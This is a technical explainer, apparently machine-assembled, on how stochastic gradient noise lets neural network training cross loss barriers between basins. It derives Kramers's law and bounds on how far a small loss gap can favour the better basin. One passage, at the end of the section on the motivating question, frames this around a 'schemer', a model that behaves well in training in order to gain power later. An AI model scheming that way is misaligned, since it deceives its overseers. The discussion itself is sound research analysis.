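# Barrier crossing and escape rates between loss basins under stochastic gradient noise

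## Loss basins, barriers and minibatch noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and its variants are the standard way to train a neural network. SGD adjusts the network's parameters in many small steps, and each step is partly random because SGD computes the direction from a small random sample of the training data. Usually the randomness just makes the path jittery, but it could also carry the network out of one region of good parameter values, across a stretch of worse ones, and into a different good region. This is called barrier crossing, and the escape rate is how often it happens.

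Chemists developed the mathematics of escape rates before neural networks existed, to work out how long a molecule stays in one stable arrangement before heat moves it into another. Their formulas apply to any particle that random pushes move around a landscape of valleys. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, traces the theory back to van 't Hoff and Arrhenius, and dates the first full proof of its refined formula to 2004. Applying the theory to neural networks requires specifying the landscape and the source of the random pushes.

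### The minibatch update

A network's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that fix how it turns an input into an output. Write them as one long list, θ. The loss L(θ) measures how badly the network does on the training data, and it is an average over the N training examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(θ, xₙ)

The gradient g(θ) is the list of slopes of L, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Plain gradient descent moves θ in the opposite direction, by an amount proportional to the learning rate η.

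Computing g(θ) takes a pass over all N examples, which is too expensive to do at every step. SGD instead draws a random minibatch of B examples, averages their gradients to get an estimate ĝ(θ), and moves by θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ĝ(θₖ). Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, rewrite this by adding and subtracting the full gradient:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η g(θₖ) − η ξₖ, where ξₖ = ĝ(θₖ) − g(θₖ)

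This is an identity, with no approximation in it so far. The term ξ is the gradient noise. It averages to zero, since a random minibatch gives the right gradient on average, so what matters is how large it is and which way it tends to point. The covariance matrix of the noise holds that information. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, give it as

C(θ) = (1/B) · [ (1/N) Σₙ gₙ(θ) gₙ(θ)ᵀ − g(θ) g(θ)ᵀ ]

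where gₙ is the gradient on example n alone. The bracket measures how widely the gradients of single examples scatter around their mean. If every example had the same gradient, the bracket would be zero and SGD would be plain gradient descent. The factor 1/B comes from averaging: a minibatch four times as large has noise half the size. (The formula assumes that B is much smaller than N. For draws without replacement, Jastrzębski and colleagues replace 1/B by 1/B − 1/N, so the noise vanishes when the minibatch is the whole dataset.)

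C also depends on θ, so the noise can be strong in one part of parameter space and weak in another. At any one point, the noise is usually anisotropic (stronger in some directions than in others). Much of the disagreement between theories of escape comes from their different assumptions about C.

### Two valleys and a pass

The loss of a network with only two parameters can be pictured as the height of the ground over a map. In one such landscape, valley A lies in the west, with a lowest loss of 0.10, and valley B lies in the east, with a lowest loss of 0.12. A ridge runs north to south between them. Its crest is at 0.70 directly between the two lowest points, but some way to the north it dips to 0.30 before climbing again.

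The two lowest points are minima. The basin of B is the region from which noiseless gradient descent ends up at B, roughly everything east of the crest. The dip at 0.30 is the saddle, the lowest point on the crest and the highest point on the best route between the valleys.

The barrier height ΔL is the loss at the saddle minus the loss at the minimum that training leaves. It is 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18 from B and 0.20 from A. The difference between these heights equals the loss gap δ between the two minima, 0.02, so when δ is small compared with ΔL, leaving the better valley is not much harder than leaving the other.

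In higher dimensions, Berglund gives the usual definition of the saddle between A and B. Every continuous path from B to A has a highest loss, and the saddle is the highest point on the path where this maximum is smallest. In nearly all smooth landscapes, the gradient at the saddle is zero, and the loss falls both ways along one direction and rises along all the others.

Curvature is the other thing the theories need. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and near a minimum θ* it gives the shape of the valley floor:

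L(θ) ≈ L(θ*) + ½ (θ − θ*)ᵀ H (θ − θ*)

The eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. At an isolated minimum they are all positive, and at a saddle exactly one is negative. The eigenvalues are large at a sharp minimum, where a small change in the parameters raises the loss a lot, and small at a flat one.

The two-parameter map is misleading in at least one respect, because the loss of a real network is close to level in most directions. In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe the Hessians of trained networks as having a few large eigenvalues and a broad mass of eigenvalues near zero. In networks with many more parameters than the data require, the best solutions typically form connected sets rather than separate points, so a basin can belong to a whole set of minima. Sharpness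 also depends on how the weights are scaled. In many common networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant changes the measured curvature but not the function the network computes.

### The lowest pass and the straight line

No one can check every path through a space with millions of dimensions, so experimenters often blend the parameters of two trained networks in varying proportions and measure how badly each blend performs. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) defines the linear barrier as the highest error on the straight line between the two networks minus the mean error of the two end points, where error is the share of wrong answers. *Model Merging* (2026) uses the same definition with loss in place of error. In the two-valley example, the linear barrier is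 0.70 − 0.11 = 0.59, about three times the true barrier height from either side.

Real networks can show a far bigger discrepancy. Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a ten-class image dataset. The networks in each pair started from the same parameters and differed only in their SGD noise. Halfway along the straight line between the trained networks, the error rose to 90%, the level of random guessing. A year earlier, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018) had looked for curved paths between ResNet-20 networks also trained on CIFAR-10 but from different starting points. Their method places a chain of intermediate networks along the straight line and moves the chain sideways downhill until it settles. On the resulting paths, the average test error rose from 8.5% at the ends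 to 8.9% at the worst point, and the training loss rose from 0.016 to 0.032.

Even those figures are only upper bounds, as Draxler and colleagues point out, because the search can settle on a decent path and miss a lower one. The straight line, which noise does not have to follow, gives a much looser upper bound. So a linear barrier near zero is good evidence that nothing separates two solutions of similar loss, but a large one could mean either that a ridge separates them or that the low-loss path between them curves.

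### SGD as a continuous random process

The escape formulas describe motion in continuous time, whereas SGD moves in steps. To connect them, let each step take η units of time, so that k steps take t = ηk. In one step the noise displaces the parameters by a random amount with covariance η²C. There are 1/η steps in a unit of time, and the covariances of independent kicks add up, so the noise contributes ηC per unit of time. In the limit of very small steps this gives a stochastic differential equation (SDE), an equation of motion with a random term:

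dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(2D(θ)) dW, with D(θ) = (η/2) C(θ)

Here ∇L is again the full gradient, and W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk. Xie and colleagues use this form.

The simplest case is uniform noise, equally strong in all directions and at all points. If a single example's gradient has variance σ² in each direction, then C is σ²/B times the identity matrix, and D shrinks to one number, the noise temperature:

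T = ησ² / (2B)

With this T, the equation is the one Berglund studies for a particle driven by thermal noise. Doubling the learning rate doubles T, and doubling the batch size halves it. Kramers's law, the classic formula for the escape time under uniform noise, depends on the barrier mainly through the ratio ΔL/T.

Papers define T with different constants. Sclocchi and Wyart (2023), in *On the different regimes of stochastic gradient descent*, use T = η/B. They warn that it is not a temperature in the full physical sense, because training does not generally reach thermal equilibrium. The scaling with η/B has experimental support, at least for moderate settings. Jastrzębski and colleagues trained an image classifier with a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 128, and also with both five times as large. The two learning curves nearly coincided when plotted against passes through the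 data.

Li, Tai and E (2015), in *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms*, illustrate the effect of this noise inside a single basin with one parameter x and two training examples, one with its lowest loss at x = 1 and the other at x = −1. The average loss is x², which has its minimum at zero, but each single-example step pulls x towards 1 or −1. By their formula, if x starts at 1 and η = 0.005, descent dominates for about the first 264 steps. After that, x wanders around zero for the rest of training with a variance of about η, or a typical distance of 0.07. A network in a basin likewise hovers a little above the minimum, and it escapes when a rare excursion reaches the saddle.

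### When the model is a fair approximation

Li, Tai and E also proved that SGD and the SDE agree in distribution when steps are small, though individual runs may differ. Over any fixed span of time, the average of any reasonably well-behaved quantity differs between the two by at most a constant times η. But with the other settings held constant, a smaller η weakens the noise, and the time to cross a barrier then grows beyond any span chosen in advance. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that their escape times agree, which has to be checked separately.

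The best evidence for realistic step sizes comes from a test in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* (Li, Malladi and Arora, 2021). The test replaces each SGD step with several smaller ones and amplifies the noise in each so that the corresponding SDE stays the same. As the number of substeps grows, the run converges to the SDE, so any change in the results exposes an error in the approximation. For an image classifier trained with batch size 128 and learning rate 0.8, the accuracy curves barely changed. With batch size 1,024 and learning rate 6.4, they converged to a different curve from SGD's. The ratio η/B is the same in both settings, so a noise temperature alone does not determine how training goes once the steps are large.

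Sclocchi and Wyart find that the description by temperature holds for small batches and large learning rates. At low temperature, the noise stops mattering and SGD behaves like plain gradient descent. Beyond a certain batch size, which grows with the size of the training set, the first step has an outsized effect on the result. Huang and Deng add that momentum, a common modification that carries part of each step into the next, also changes the effective temperature.

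The SDE also assumes Gaussian noise, in which very large kicks almost never occur. An average over many examples tends towards a Gaussian, and Xie and colleagues found that a small network's minibatch noise was close to Gaussian for batch sizes above 16. In experiments by Li, Malladi and Arora, ordinary SGD reached 89.4% test accuracy, full-gradient descent with artificial Gaussian noise of the same covariance reached 89.3%, and full-gradient descent with no noise reached 75.5%. This supports the Gaussian assumption for ordinary training, but is weaker evidence for escapes, which are rare events. Two kinds of noise with equal covariance could train equally accurate networks while differing a lot in how often they produce a very large kick. Huang and Deng report that researchers still dispute whether gradient noise has heavy tails, which would make such kicks more common, and that in language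 models the large gradients may come from the uneven frequencies of words.

Recent work uses the model with these reservations. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) lists deviations at large ratios of learning rate to batch size among the model's known limits, and *Unbiased and Sign Compression in Distributed Learning* (2025) treats SDEs chiefly as simplifying tools for building intuition. This view seems about right for escape times too. The model is good for identifying which quantities matter and how strongly, but a specific number of steps it predicts needs experimental confirmation.

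### The question

Suppose a training problem has two solutions, A and B, and the loss at A is slightly lower, by a gap δ. A barrier of height ΔL, measured from B, separates them, and training starts on B's side. Without noise, the network goes to B and stays there. With noise, it eventually crosses to A. Crossing back is harder because the barrier is higher by δ when measured from A. If the escape time is short compared with the training run, the network can move back and forth, and A's small advantage can affect the outcome. If the escape time is far longer than the run, the network ends at B regardless of A's lower loss.

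The same question comes up in AI safety about a schemer, a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer uses some of its computation for the deception. If an honest model could use that computation to reach a slightly lower loss, training might replace the schemer with the honest model, but this depends in part on whether training can get from one to the other.

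## Escape under uniform noise, and the limit it sets on choosing between basins

The time a network stays in valley B before noise carries it over to A is simple to calculate when the noise is uniform. Minibatch noise isn't uniform, since it tends to follow the curvature of the loss. But the other theories of escape start from the uniform case, which also shows how a difference in loss can fail to affect the outcome.

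Kramers (1940), in *Brownian Motion in a Field of Force and the Diffusion Model*, studied the speed of chemical reactions by considering a particle in an energy well, jostled by the surrounding fluid. He calculated the particle's probability per unit time of escaping over the barrier. With loss in place of energy and a parameter in place of position, the particle's motion becomes the continuous-time model of SGD with noise temperature T.

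### Kramers's derivation in one dimension

In a network with a single parameter θ, let a be the bottom of the valley that training leaves and b the top of the pass (a point on the ridge, unrelated to valley B). Suppose a very large number of training runs are in this valley, each with its own noise, and let P(θ) be the density of runs at θ. The escape rate is the number of runs that cross the top per unit of time, divided by the number of runs in the valley.

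The number in the valley comes first. Kramers assumes that the barrier is high compared with T. The runs then spread out over the valley floor long before a noticeable share of them has left, and their density there settles into the form in which descent and noise balance:

P(θ) ≈ P(a) · exp(−(L(θ) − L(a)) / T)

Close to a, the loss is roughly L(a) + ½L″(a)(θ − a)², so this density is a bell curve with variance T/L″(a). The area under it gives the number of runs in the valley:

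M = P(a) · √(2πT / L″(a))

Next comes the flow J, the net number of runs that pass a given point per unit of time. Descent moves runs downhill at speed −L′(θ), and noise spreads them from crowded places to empty ones:

J = −L′(θ) P(θ) − T P′(θ) = −T · exp(−L/T) · d/dθ [exp(L/T) · P]

The second form is the same expression rewritten so that it can be integrated. Because the leak is slow, J is nearly the same at every point between a and some point c on the far side. Hardly any runs have reached c yet, so P(c) is about zero. Multiplying both sides by exp(L/T) and integrating from a to c gives

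J · ∫ₐᶜ exp(L(θ)/T) dθ = T · P(a) · exp(L(a)/T)

The integrand is far larger at the top of the pass than anywhere else, so only the shape of the loss near b matters. There the loss is roughly L(b) − ½|L″(b)|(θ − b)², and the integral is again the area under a bell curve, exp(L(b)/T) · √(2πT/|L″(b)|). Solving for J:

J = T · P(a) · √(|L″(b)| / (2πT)) · exp(−ΔL/T)

Dividing J by M removes P(a), and T cancels everywhere except in the exponential. This leaves Kramers's law:

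r = √(L″(a) |L″(b)|) / (2π) · exp(−ΔL/T)

The escape time is 1/r, or 1/(ηr) SGD steps. The barrier out of valley B is 0.18 high. If both curvatures are 1 and T is 0.02, the escape time is about 51,000 time units, or 510,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Doubling the batch size halves T and raises the escape time to about 410 million units.

The derivation assumes a steady leak, which is an approximation. In one dimension this approximation is unnecessary, because the average crossing time has an exact formula as a double integral. Berglund evaluates that integral for weak noise and recovers Kramers's expression, with a relative error that shrinks like √T.

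Berglund also sketches a proof that makes the exponential easier to understand by dividing the time in the valley into equal stretches. In each stretch, the network has the same small chance of escaping, about exp(−ΔL/T), and if it doesn't escape, it returns to near the bottom. Escape times therefore follow an exponential distribution when the noise is weak. About 37% of runs are still in the valley after one average escape time, and a run that lasts a hundredth of that time has about a 1% chance of escaping. When a run escapes, its most likely route up is the path of noiseless gradient descent in reverse.

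Kramers's particle also had mass, which plain SGD lacks. The result above is his strong-friction limit, in which the particle loses its speed almost at once. With moderate friction he found a different factor in front of the exponential. With very weak friction he found another, because the particle then gains the energy it needs only slowly. The factor exp(−ΔL/T) is the same in all three cases. SGD with momentum resembles a particle with mass, so if T is the effective temperature with momentum included, momentum should change the escape time much less than a change in the barrier or the temperature would.

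### The many-dimensional formula

For a network with many parameters, the corresponding result is the Eyring–Kramers formula:

τ ≈ (2π / |λ₁|) · √(|det H_b| / det H_a) · exp(ΔL/T)

Here τ is the escape time, H_a and H_b are the Hessians at the minimum and at the saddle, and λ₁ is the only negative eigenvalue of H_b. The determinant of each Hessian is the product of its eigenvalues. With a single parameter, the formula reduces to Kramers's law.

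Through the determinants, the escape time depends on the width of the valley relative to the width of the pass. A valley with small curvatures holds more runs at a given density, so a smaller share of them leaves per unit of time. A pass with small curvatures across the direction of travel lets more runs through. In the 2004 proof, as Berglund presents it, the escape time is again a ratio. The numerator is the population of the valley, as in Kramers's argument, and the denominator is a "capacity", a term from electrostatics, which measures how easily runs flow through the pass.

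The width of the barrier along the direction of travel has little effect on the escape rate, since it enters only through the curvature at the top. A tall, thin barrier is therefore about as hard to cross with this kind of noise as a tall, thick one. Shen, Herman and colleagues (2026), in *From Quantum Tunneling to Classical Optimization through Instantons*, contrast this with quantum tunnelling, where the exponent depends on both the height and the thickness of the barrier.

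Xie and colleagues state the same formula for gradient descent with artificial uniform noise added at each step, a method that goes by the name of Langevin dynamics. They list what it requires:

- The loss is close to quadratic around the minimum and the saddle.
- The runs in the valley are in quasi-equilibrium, meaning that they settle there much faster than they leave.
- The noise is weak compared with the barrier.
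- One pass carries nearly all the traffic.

The last condition is easy to relax. If several passes join the same two valleys, the escape rates through them add, so two passes with equal rates halve the escape time compared with one.

The quadratic condition is a bigger problem for neural networks, which have many directions of almost no curvature. Berglund notes that the formula fails when an eigenvalue is exactly zero, because the factor in front then becomes zero or infinite. The true factor is finite, but it depends on higher-order terms of the loss and on the noise strength. The exponential part is more robust, since an older line of proof that does not give the factor in front still shows that T · ln τ approaches ΔL as the noise weakens. So for a network it is reasonable to trust the dependence on ΔL/T and to treat the factor in front as uncertain, possibly by several orders of magnitude.

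With more than two valleys, the average escape time can be a poor description of what most runs do. In a three-valley example from Berglund, a particle starts in the shallowest valley and nearly always goes straight to the deepest. Very occasionally it falls into the third valley instead, and it stays there so long that these rare cases dominate the average time to reach the deepest valley.

Xie and colleagues tested the formula in 2020 by simulating escapes under injected noise, 100 times for each setting, on a standard test function and a small neural network. As the formula predicts, the logarithm of the escape time grew in proportion to 1/T. When they rescaled the parameters so that every curvature rose by a factor k while the barrier height stayed the same, the escape rate rose in proportion to k, which also matches the formula. More recently, Shen and colleagues simulated SGD with injected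 noise on mathematical test functions of increasing dimension, and the escape times followed the scaling they had derived from the barrier height. These experiments are good tests of the mathematics under the uniform noise that the formula assumes.

### The gap fixes the odds and the barrier fixes the wait

Kramers's law gives the time until a crossing. It does not yet give the share of runs that end up in the better valley.

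If training went on forever at constant T, the runs would spread over both valleys with a density proportional to exp(−L/T). Adding up the density in each valley, with the same bell-curve approximation as before, gives the long-run odds:

P(A) / P(B) = √(det H_B / det H_A) · exp(δ/T)

where H_A and H_B are the Hessians at the two minima. For equal curvature the odds are exp(δ/T), and the height of the barrier does not appear. The escape rates lead to the same answer. Since the climb from A is higher by δ, crossings from B to A are exp(δ/T) times as frequent, for each run in the valley, as crossings back.

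The barrier instead determines how long the odds take to establish themselves, and that time grows as exp(ΔL/T). Temperature therefore pulls in two directions. In the two-valley example, with a gap of 0.02, a climb of 0.18 and curvatures of 1:

| Noise temperature T | Escape time from B | Long-run odds for A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | about 570 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 0.02 | about 51,000 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 410 million | 7.4 to 1 |

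*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Large Batch Training in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) distinguishes between SGD's behavior in a finite run and in the long run, assuming equal noise in all directions. Within a finite run, the Eyring–Kramers formula applies, and a large batch can trap the network in a sharp minimum. In the long run, the odds between two minima of equal loss depend only on their curvature, not on the learning rate or batch size. However, the time to reach those odds may grow exponentially with the number of parameters. The paper also reports that small networks trained on handwritten digits moved to flatter regions sooner when the ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) was larger. This is consistent with the theory but is weak evidence for crossings, since a network can drift towards flatter regions without crossing a barrier.

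Shen and colleagues study the same conflict as an optimization problem, asking how long noisy descent takes if the noise must also be weak enough to keep the parameters within a fixed distance of the best minimum. In their analysis, the permitted temperature is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions d, so the escape time grows exponentially with d even under the best choice of noise. Staying within a fixed distance of the minimum is a stricter requirement than choosing between basins needs, because a network can be far from the exact minimum of A, through small displacements in very many directions, and still be in A's basin.

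### How far a small gap can tilt a run of limited length

The calculation below is the author's own. It combines Kramers's law with the long-run odds to bound how strongly a loss gap can favour the better basin within a limited training run.

Define the relaxation time as t₀ = 2π / √(L″(a)|L″(b)|), the inverse of the factor in front of Kramers's exponential. It is a few times as long as gradient descent takes to settle in the valley, and it can be thought of as the time one attempt at escape takes. Suppose training lasts n relaxation times. The expected number of crossings from B is then n · exp(−ΔL/T). For this to be at least one, the temperature must satisfy

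T ≥ ΔL / ln n

The long-run odds are exp(δ/T), which get worse as T rises, so the best odds come from the lowest temperature that still permits a crossing. Substituting it gives

ln(odds for A) ≤ (δ/ΔL) · ln n, or equivalently, odds ≤ n^(δ/ΔL)

The limit no longer depends on the temperature. Under these assumptions, the learning rate and batch size can change the limit only by changing n, and the limit depends on n only through its logarithm. The size of the gap relative to the barrier matters most.

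With a million relaxation times and a loss gap of 0.001, the limits are:

| Barrier height ΔL | Lowest useful T | Best odds for A | Share of runs in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0072 | 1.15 to 1 | 53% |
| 0.02 | 0.0014 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 0.005 | 0.00036 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 0.002 | 0.00014 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

With a barrier of 0.1, training ends in the better basin at most about 53% of the time, compared with almost always for a barrier of 0.002. Longer training hardly helps with the higher barrier, since reaching odds of 10 to 1 would require n to be 10¹⁰⁰.

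The figures are slightly too favorable for a run that starts in B. With one expected crossing, the run still has a fair chance of never crossing, so the temperature has to be a little higher than the minimum. For the barrier of 0.002, the best constant temperature gives about 320 to 1 instead of 1,000 to 1. For the barrier of 0.1, the result is still 53 to 47. If the temperature is well below the minimum, the run almost certainly ends in the valley where it began, and the loss gap does not affect the outcome through crossing.

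Some of the assumptions matter much more than others. The weak-noise condition is safe here because the barrier is T ln n, or about 14T, at the lowest useful temperature. Assuming a single pass is also fairly harmless. If m equally good passes join the valleys, nm replaces n in the bound, and even a million passes over the barrier of 0.1 would only move the limit from 53:47 to about 57:43.

Equal curvature is a much stronger assumption. Suppose A is 1% flatter than B in each of 1,000 directions. The factor √(det H_B / det H_A) then multiplies the long-run odds for A by about 145, while the loss gap in the first row of the table multiplies them by 1.15. If B is flatter, the same factor lowers the odds for A. In a large network, differences in basin width could easily outweigh a small difference in loss, although the bound on the effect of the loss gap itself would still hold.

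The bound also requires the noise to be uniform. If the noise strength varies from place to place, the long-run density is no longer proportional to exp(−L/T), and both the odds and the escape time change. Finally, the calculation assumes constant T, whereas most training runs lower the learning rate over time.

### What slow cooling changes

Gradually lowering the temperature seems to resolve the conflict. High noise at the start lets the network cross barriers easily, and the odds of it being in the lower-loss basin improve as the noise falls. Simulated annealing, an optimization method named after the slow cooling of metals, uses this idea.

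Stella, Santoro and Tosatti, in *Optimization by Quantum Annealing*, worked through the case of two valleys in one dimension. They started with T equal to the height of the barrier and lowered it steadily to zero. The density quickly sharpened into two narrow peaks, one in each valley, so that only the share of the probability in each peak was left to follow. In the notation used here, the share p in the worse valley B changes as

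dp/dt = r₀ · [(1 − p) · exp(−(ΔL + δ)/T) − p · exp(−ΔL/T)]

where r₀ is a constant, the first term counts arrivals from A, and the second counts departures from B. While T is high, both terms are large and p keeps up with its long-run value. As T falls, both shrink exponentially, and at some temperature T_f the crossings become too rare to keep up. This is freezing. The odds then stay near exp(δ/T_f), the value they had at that moment, however much further the temperature falls. An appendix on simulated annealing in *Open system quantum annealing in mean field models with exponential degeneracy* (2015) uses the same picture, taking both the odds of success and the relaxation time at the freezing point.

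Freezing happens when the escape time becomes about as long as the time the run spends near that temperature, so T_f is again roughly ΔL / ln n, where n is now the number of relaxation times spent near T_f. The limit on the odds is therefore about the same as before. The advantage of cooling is convenience, because the run passes through the best temperature without anyone having to know the barrier height, and the fading noise then lets the network settle at the bottom of whichever basin it is in.

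If the bound is right, the share of runs left in the worse valley should fall as a power law in the length of the cooling, n^(−δ/ΔL). Published work supports this. Stella and colleagues refer to a known power law, which they credit to Huse and Fisher, for the excess energy left after cooling a two-valley system. *Monte Carlo studies of quantum and classical annealing on a double-well* reports that in its calculation of the evolving density, the ratio of the gap to the barrier alone controlled the result, and making the two valleys different in shape had little effect. That last finding comes from one dimension, so the concern about small curvature differences in thousands of directions remains.

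How slow would the cooling have to be for the better valley to win with certainty? Hajek answered this in 1988, in *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing*, for an algorithm that moves in random steps and accepts some uphill moves. Let d* be the depth of the deepest local minimum that is not the global one, where depth means the climb needed to get from there to somewhere lower. With only two valleys, d* is ΔL measured from B. If Tₖ is the temperature at step k, the algorithm finds the global minimum with a probability approaching 1 if and only if

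Σₖ exp(−d*/Tₖ) = ∞

Each term is roughly the chance that an attempt made at step k succeeds. Successful attempts continue indefinitely if the sum is infinite, but if it is finite, the algorithm has a nonzero chance of staying stuck forever.

For the schedule Tₖ = c / ln(1 + k), each term of the sum equals (1 + k)^(−d*/c), so the sum is infinite exactly when c is at least d*. At step n, the fastest schedule of this form that meets Hajek's condition has a temperature of about ΔL / ln n, which is the lowest useful temperature in the time-budget calculation, so the system is always close to freezing. This cooling is so slow that the temperature at step one million does not halve until step one trillion, whereas many neural network training runs bring the learning rate close to zero before they end.

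The same threshold holds for the continuous process that serves as the model of SGD. Tang and Zhou (2021), in *Simulated Annealing from Continuum to Discretization*, credit Holley and colleagues with the proof that cooling below the threshold can fail, and Miclo with the proof that cooling above it succeeds. Their own contribution is the speed. If the temperature falls as E / ln t, with E greater than the barrier d*, the chance that the loss is still more than δ above its minimum at time t is at most about

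C · t^(−q), where q is the smaller of δ/E and ½(1 − d*/E)

For a barrier of 0.1 and a gap of 0.001, the best choice is E = 0.102, which gives q ≈ 0.0098. Reducing the upper bound on the failure probability by a factor of ten would then take about 10¹⁰² times as long. Tang and Zhou leave open whether the true rate is better, but the exponent is close to the gap divided by the barrier, as in the power law for two valleys. Their estimate of the constant C also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

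In the discrete version of their algorithm, Tang and Zhou choose the step size and the temperature separately. In SGD the learning rate η controls both, so reducing η to lower the temperature T by a factor of ten also leaves a tenth as many escape attempts in the same number of steps. Raising the batch size lowers T without reducing the number of attempts.

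## Noise that follows the curvature of the loss

Minibatch noise, unlike uniform noise, is much stronger in directions where the loss curves sharply. The noise that drives the network out of a valley is therefore much stronger in sharp valleys than in flat ones, and this changes which basins training tends to settle in.

### Why sharp directions are noisy

If moving the parameters in some direction leaves the loss on every example unchanged, no example has a gradient in that direction, so the direction has no noise and no curvature. Noise and curvature are usually both large in directions where the losses on individual examples change a lot.

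For some losses there is an exact version of this link. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, is ℓ = −ln p(y|x, θ), where p is the probability that the network gives to the label y for the input x. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives the link from the fact that the probabilities of all possible labels add up to 1. They do so at every θ, so all derivatives of the sum are zero, and working out the second derivative gives

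E[∂ᵢℓ · ∂ⱼℓ] = E[∂ᵢ∂ⱼℓ]

Here ∂ᵢ is the partial derivative with respect to parameter i, and E is an average over labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. The left-hand side is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how widely the gradients scatter, and the right-hand side is the average Hessian.

Applying this to SGD takes two approximations. Near a minimum the average gradient is close to zero, so C is close to the average of gₙgₙᵀ divided by B. If the network's predicted probabilities also match the frequencies of the labels in the data, the average over the data equals the average over the predictions, and

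C ≈ H/B, so D ≈ (η/2B) · H

In a model of a biased coin, the variance of the gradient equals the curvature of the loss at the minimum. The model has one parameter θ and gives heads the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). If 90% of the training examples are heads, the minimum is at p = 0.9. The gradient there is −0.1 on each head and 0.9 on each tail, so its mean is zero and its variance is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The curvature is p(1 − p), which is also 0.09.

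In 2020, Xie and colleagues compared C with H/B in a small network trained on handwritten digits and found a correlation of up to 0.999. The relation held approximately even before training, when the network was far from any minimum. On a second dataset, C was 1.004 times H/B. At a saddle, where one curvature is negative, they use its absolute value because a variance cannot be negative.

### Where the relation fails

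The coin is a special case because its labels are random. In most classification datasets each input has one fixed label, so the predictions match the data only if the network gives every correct label a probability of exactly 1. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that this would require infinitely large weights. The Fisher argument therefore does not strictly apply to any network that training produces.

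The error can be large. Suppose there are two kinds of input, each with its own fixed label, and the coin formula now gives the probability of the correct label. At p = 0.9, every gradient has size 0.1, so the noise variance for a single example is at most 0.01. The curvature is still 0.09, so the relation overstates the noise by a factor of at least 9. At p = 0.99, the factor is at least 99.

Zhang and colleagues also object that the units in C = H/B do not match. Doubling the loss doubles H but quadruples C, so the equation can hold for at most one scale of the loss. This objection is weaker for cross-entropy than for squared error, because the natural logarithm fixes the scale of cross-entropy, while the scale of squared error is arbitrary.

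In place of the Fisher argument, Zhang and colleagues compare pairs of similar examples with the same label and work out what change in the weights would have the same effect as swapping one for the other. They conclude that C follows the average of the squared Hessians of single examples, whereas H is the average of those Hessians themselves. The noise then grows at least as fast as the curvature. If Cᵢᵢ is the noise variance along the i-th eigenvector of H and Hᵢᵢ is the curvature there, their measurements fit

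Cᵢᵢ ∝ Hᵢᵢ^γ, with γ between 1 and 2

The exponent γ was close to 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy. These fits cover the thousand sharpest directions within single fully connected layers. Different layers had different exponents, so the network as a whole need not follow one power law. The main directions of the noise matched those of the Hessian well. In an image classifier, the average correlation between the noise in different Hessian directions was about 0.07, compared with about 0.2 after a random rotation of the noise.

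Other recent papers disagree on how general the link between noise and curvature is. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that noise variance is proportional to curvature, up to constants, in the model it analyzes. *TPV* (2025) derives a weaker result for squared error on a fixed dataset, where the total noise is roughly proportional to the total curvature. The proportionality factor includes the variance of the network's remaining errors, so the noise shrinks as the fit improves. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) treats the proportionality as an empirical observation with no general theoretical basis.

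There is therefore good evidence that noise aligns with sharp directions, but not for the constant in C ≈ H/B. Theories of escape also need the constant, because they compare noise between basins. Zhang and colleagues' power law describes how noise varies across directions at a single point, so it could hold at two minima with different constants.

### How quickly aligned noise lifts the network

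In *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed measuring the effect of alignment by how much the expected loss rises in a short time t when the network starts exactly at a minimum. They call this increase the escaping efficiency.

Let Σ = ηC be the covariance that noise adds per unit of time, and suppose that it is constant and that the valley is quadratic. Each eigenvector of H can then be treated separately. Along a direction with curvature λᵢ and noise Σᵢᵢ, noise widens the spread of runs and descent narrows it, so the variance vᵢ changes as

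dvᵢ/dt = Σᵢᵢ − 2λᵢvᵢ, which gives vᵢ = Σᵢᵢ · (1 − exp(−2λᵢt)) / (2λᵢ)

The expected rise in loss is the sum of ½λᵢvᵢ over all directions:

E[L(θₜ) − L(θ₀)] = ¼ Σᵢ Σᵢᵢ · (1 − exp(−2λᵢt)) ≈ (t/2) · Tr(HΣ)

The trace Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix, so Tr(HΣ) is the sum of curvature times noise over all directions. Noise raises the loss quickly along sharp directions and hardly at all along flat ones. The approximation holds for short times.

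A fair comparison keeps the total noise Tr(Σ) fixed and changes only its distribution across directions. The distribution matters only if the curvatures differ, in which case the climb is fastest when all the noise lies along the sharpest direction. Noise proportional to the Hessian gives a rate between that maximum and the rate for uniform noise. Suppose ten of 1,000 directions have curvature 1 and the rest have curvature 0.001. With a total noise of 1, Tr(HΣ) is 0.011 for uniform noise and 0.91 for noise proportional to H, about 83 times as much.

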